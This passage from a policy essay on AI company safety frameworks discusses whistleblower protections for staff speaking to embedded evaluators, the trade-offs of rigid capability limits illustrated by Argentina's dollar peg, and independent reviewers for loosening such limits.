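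Other employees may become more cautious whoever is right. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in shares that the company could withhold on dismissal. If the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of losing them by talking to an evaluator, each conversation has an expected cost of $50,000. The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI increase this worry. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't rely on the on-site assessors to hear a report of a missed safeguard in confidence.

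Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's models paused until there was independent oversight. By then OpenAI was already resuming training. A more lasting protection would let staff tell embedded evaluators in confidence whether the company was following its framework, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputes over those disclosures. OpenAI could agree to both without giving up its right to dismiss people who leak trade secrets.

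### The cost of a hard limit

All of these mechanisms would make a bad limit as hard to change as a good one. In 1991, Argentina made a promise that was very hard to break when it fixed the peso to the dollar by law. Inflation fell from more than 1,000% a year to single digits within a few years. But when the economy slumped at the end of the decade, devaluation would have ruined people with debts in dollars, so governments kept the fixed rate until it collapsed. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002.

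The smaller the harm a limit prevents, the more certain a company should be before making the limit rigid. In the earlier example, relaxing the rule was worth 1.6 to the company, and a dangerous model did 2 of harm to others. A rigid limit would prevent a net loss of 0.4 if the model was dangerous, but give up a gain of 1.6 if it was safe. The limit would be worth having only if more than 80% of the models it stopped were dangerous. If the harm were 10, that threshold would drop to 16%. So a rigid limit makes sense for possible catastrophes even when the company doubts that the limit is set at the right level, and much less sense for moderate harms.

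A stricter rule also gives a company more reason to conclude that the rule does not apply, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's capability judgements showed. A framework can reduce that pressure by requiring protections in stages, so that no single finding forces a ruinous pause. It can also leave the judgement to evaluators who lose nothing if the model is delayed.

To leave room for revision, a company could tighten a limit at once but loosen it only for models it had not yet started to train. It would then make the decision to loosen a limit before it had spent money on training the models affected. If a threshold turned out to be badly wrong for an existing model, the company could ask for an exemption that covered only that model and expired after a few months.

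People who gain from a release should not decide on either kind of request. The reviewers would need technical knowledge and fixed terms that the company could not cut short, and they could not own shares in the company or its rivals. Their pay should come from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Sweden applies a similar principle to its constitution. Parliament must approve any change twice, with a general election in between, so the politicians who propose a change may not be the ones who complete it.

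Such reviewers could be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice the benefits lost by delaying a model. A deadline and a duty to publish their reasons would help. If they miss the deadline, the existing limit should stay in force, since otherwise a company could get it relaxed by overwhelming them with paperwork.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment might have passed this kind of review, since no finished model was waiting. But the company would have had to convince reviewers with no stake in its success that pausing alone was more dangerous than going ahead, and they could have asked for something stronger than a roadmap in return.
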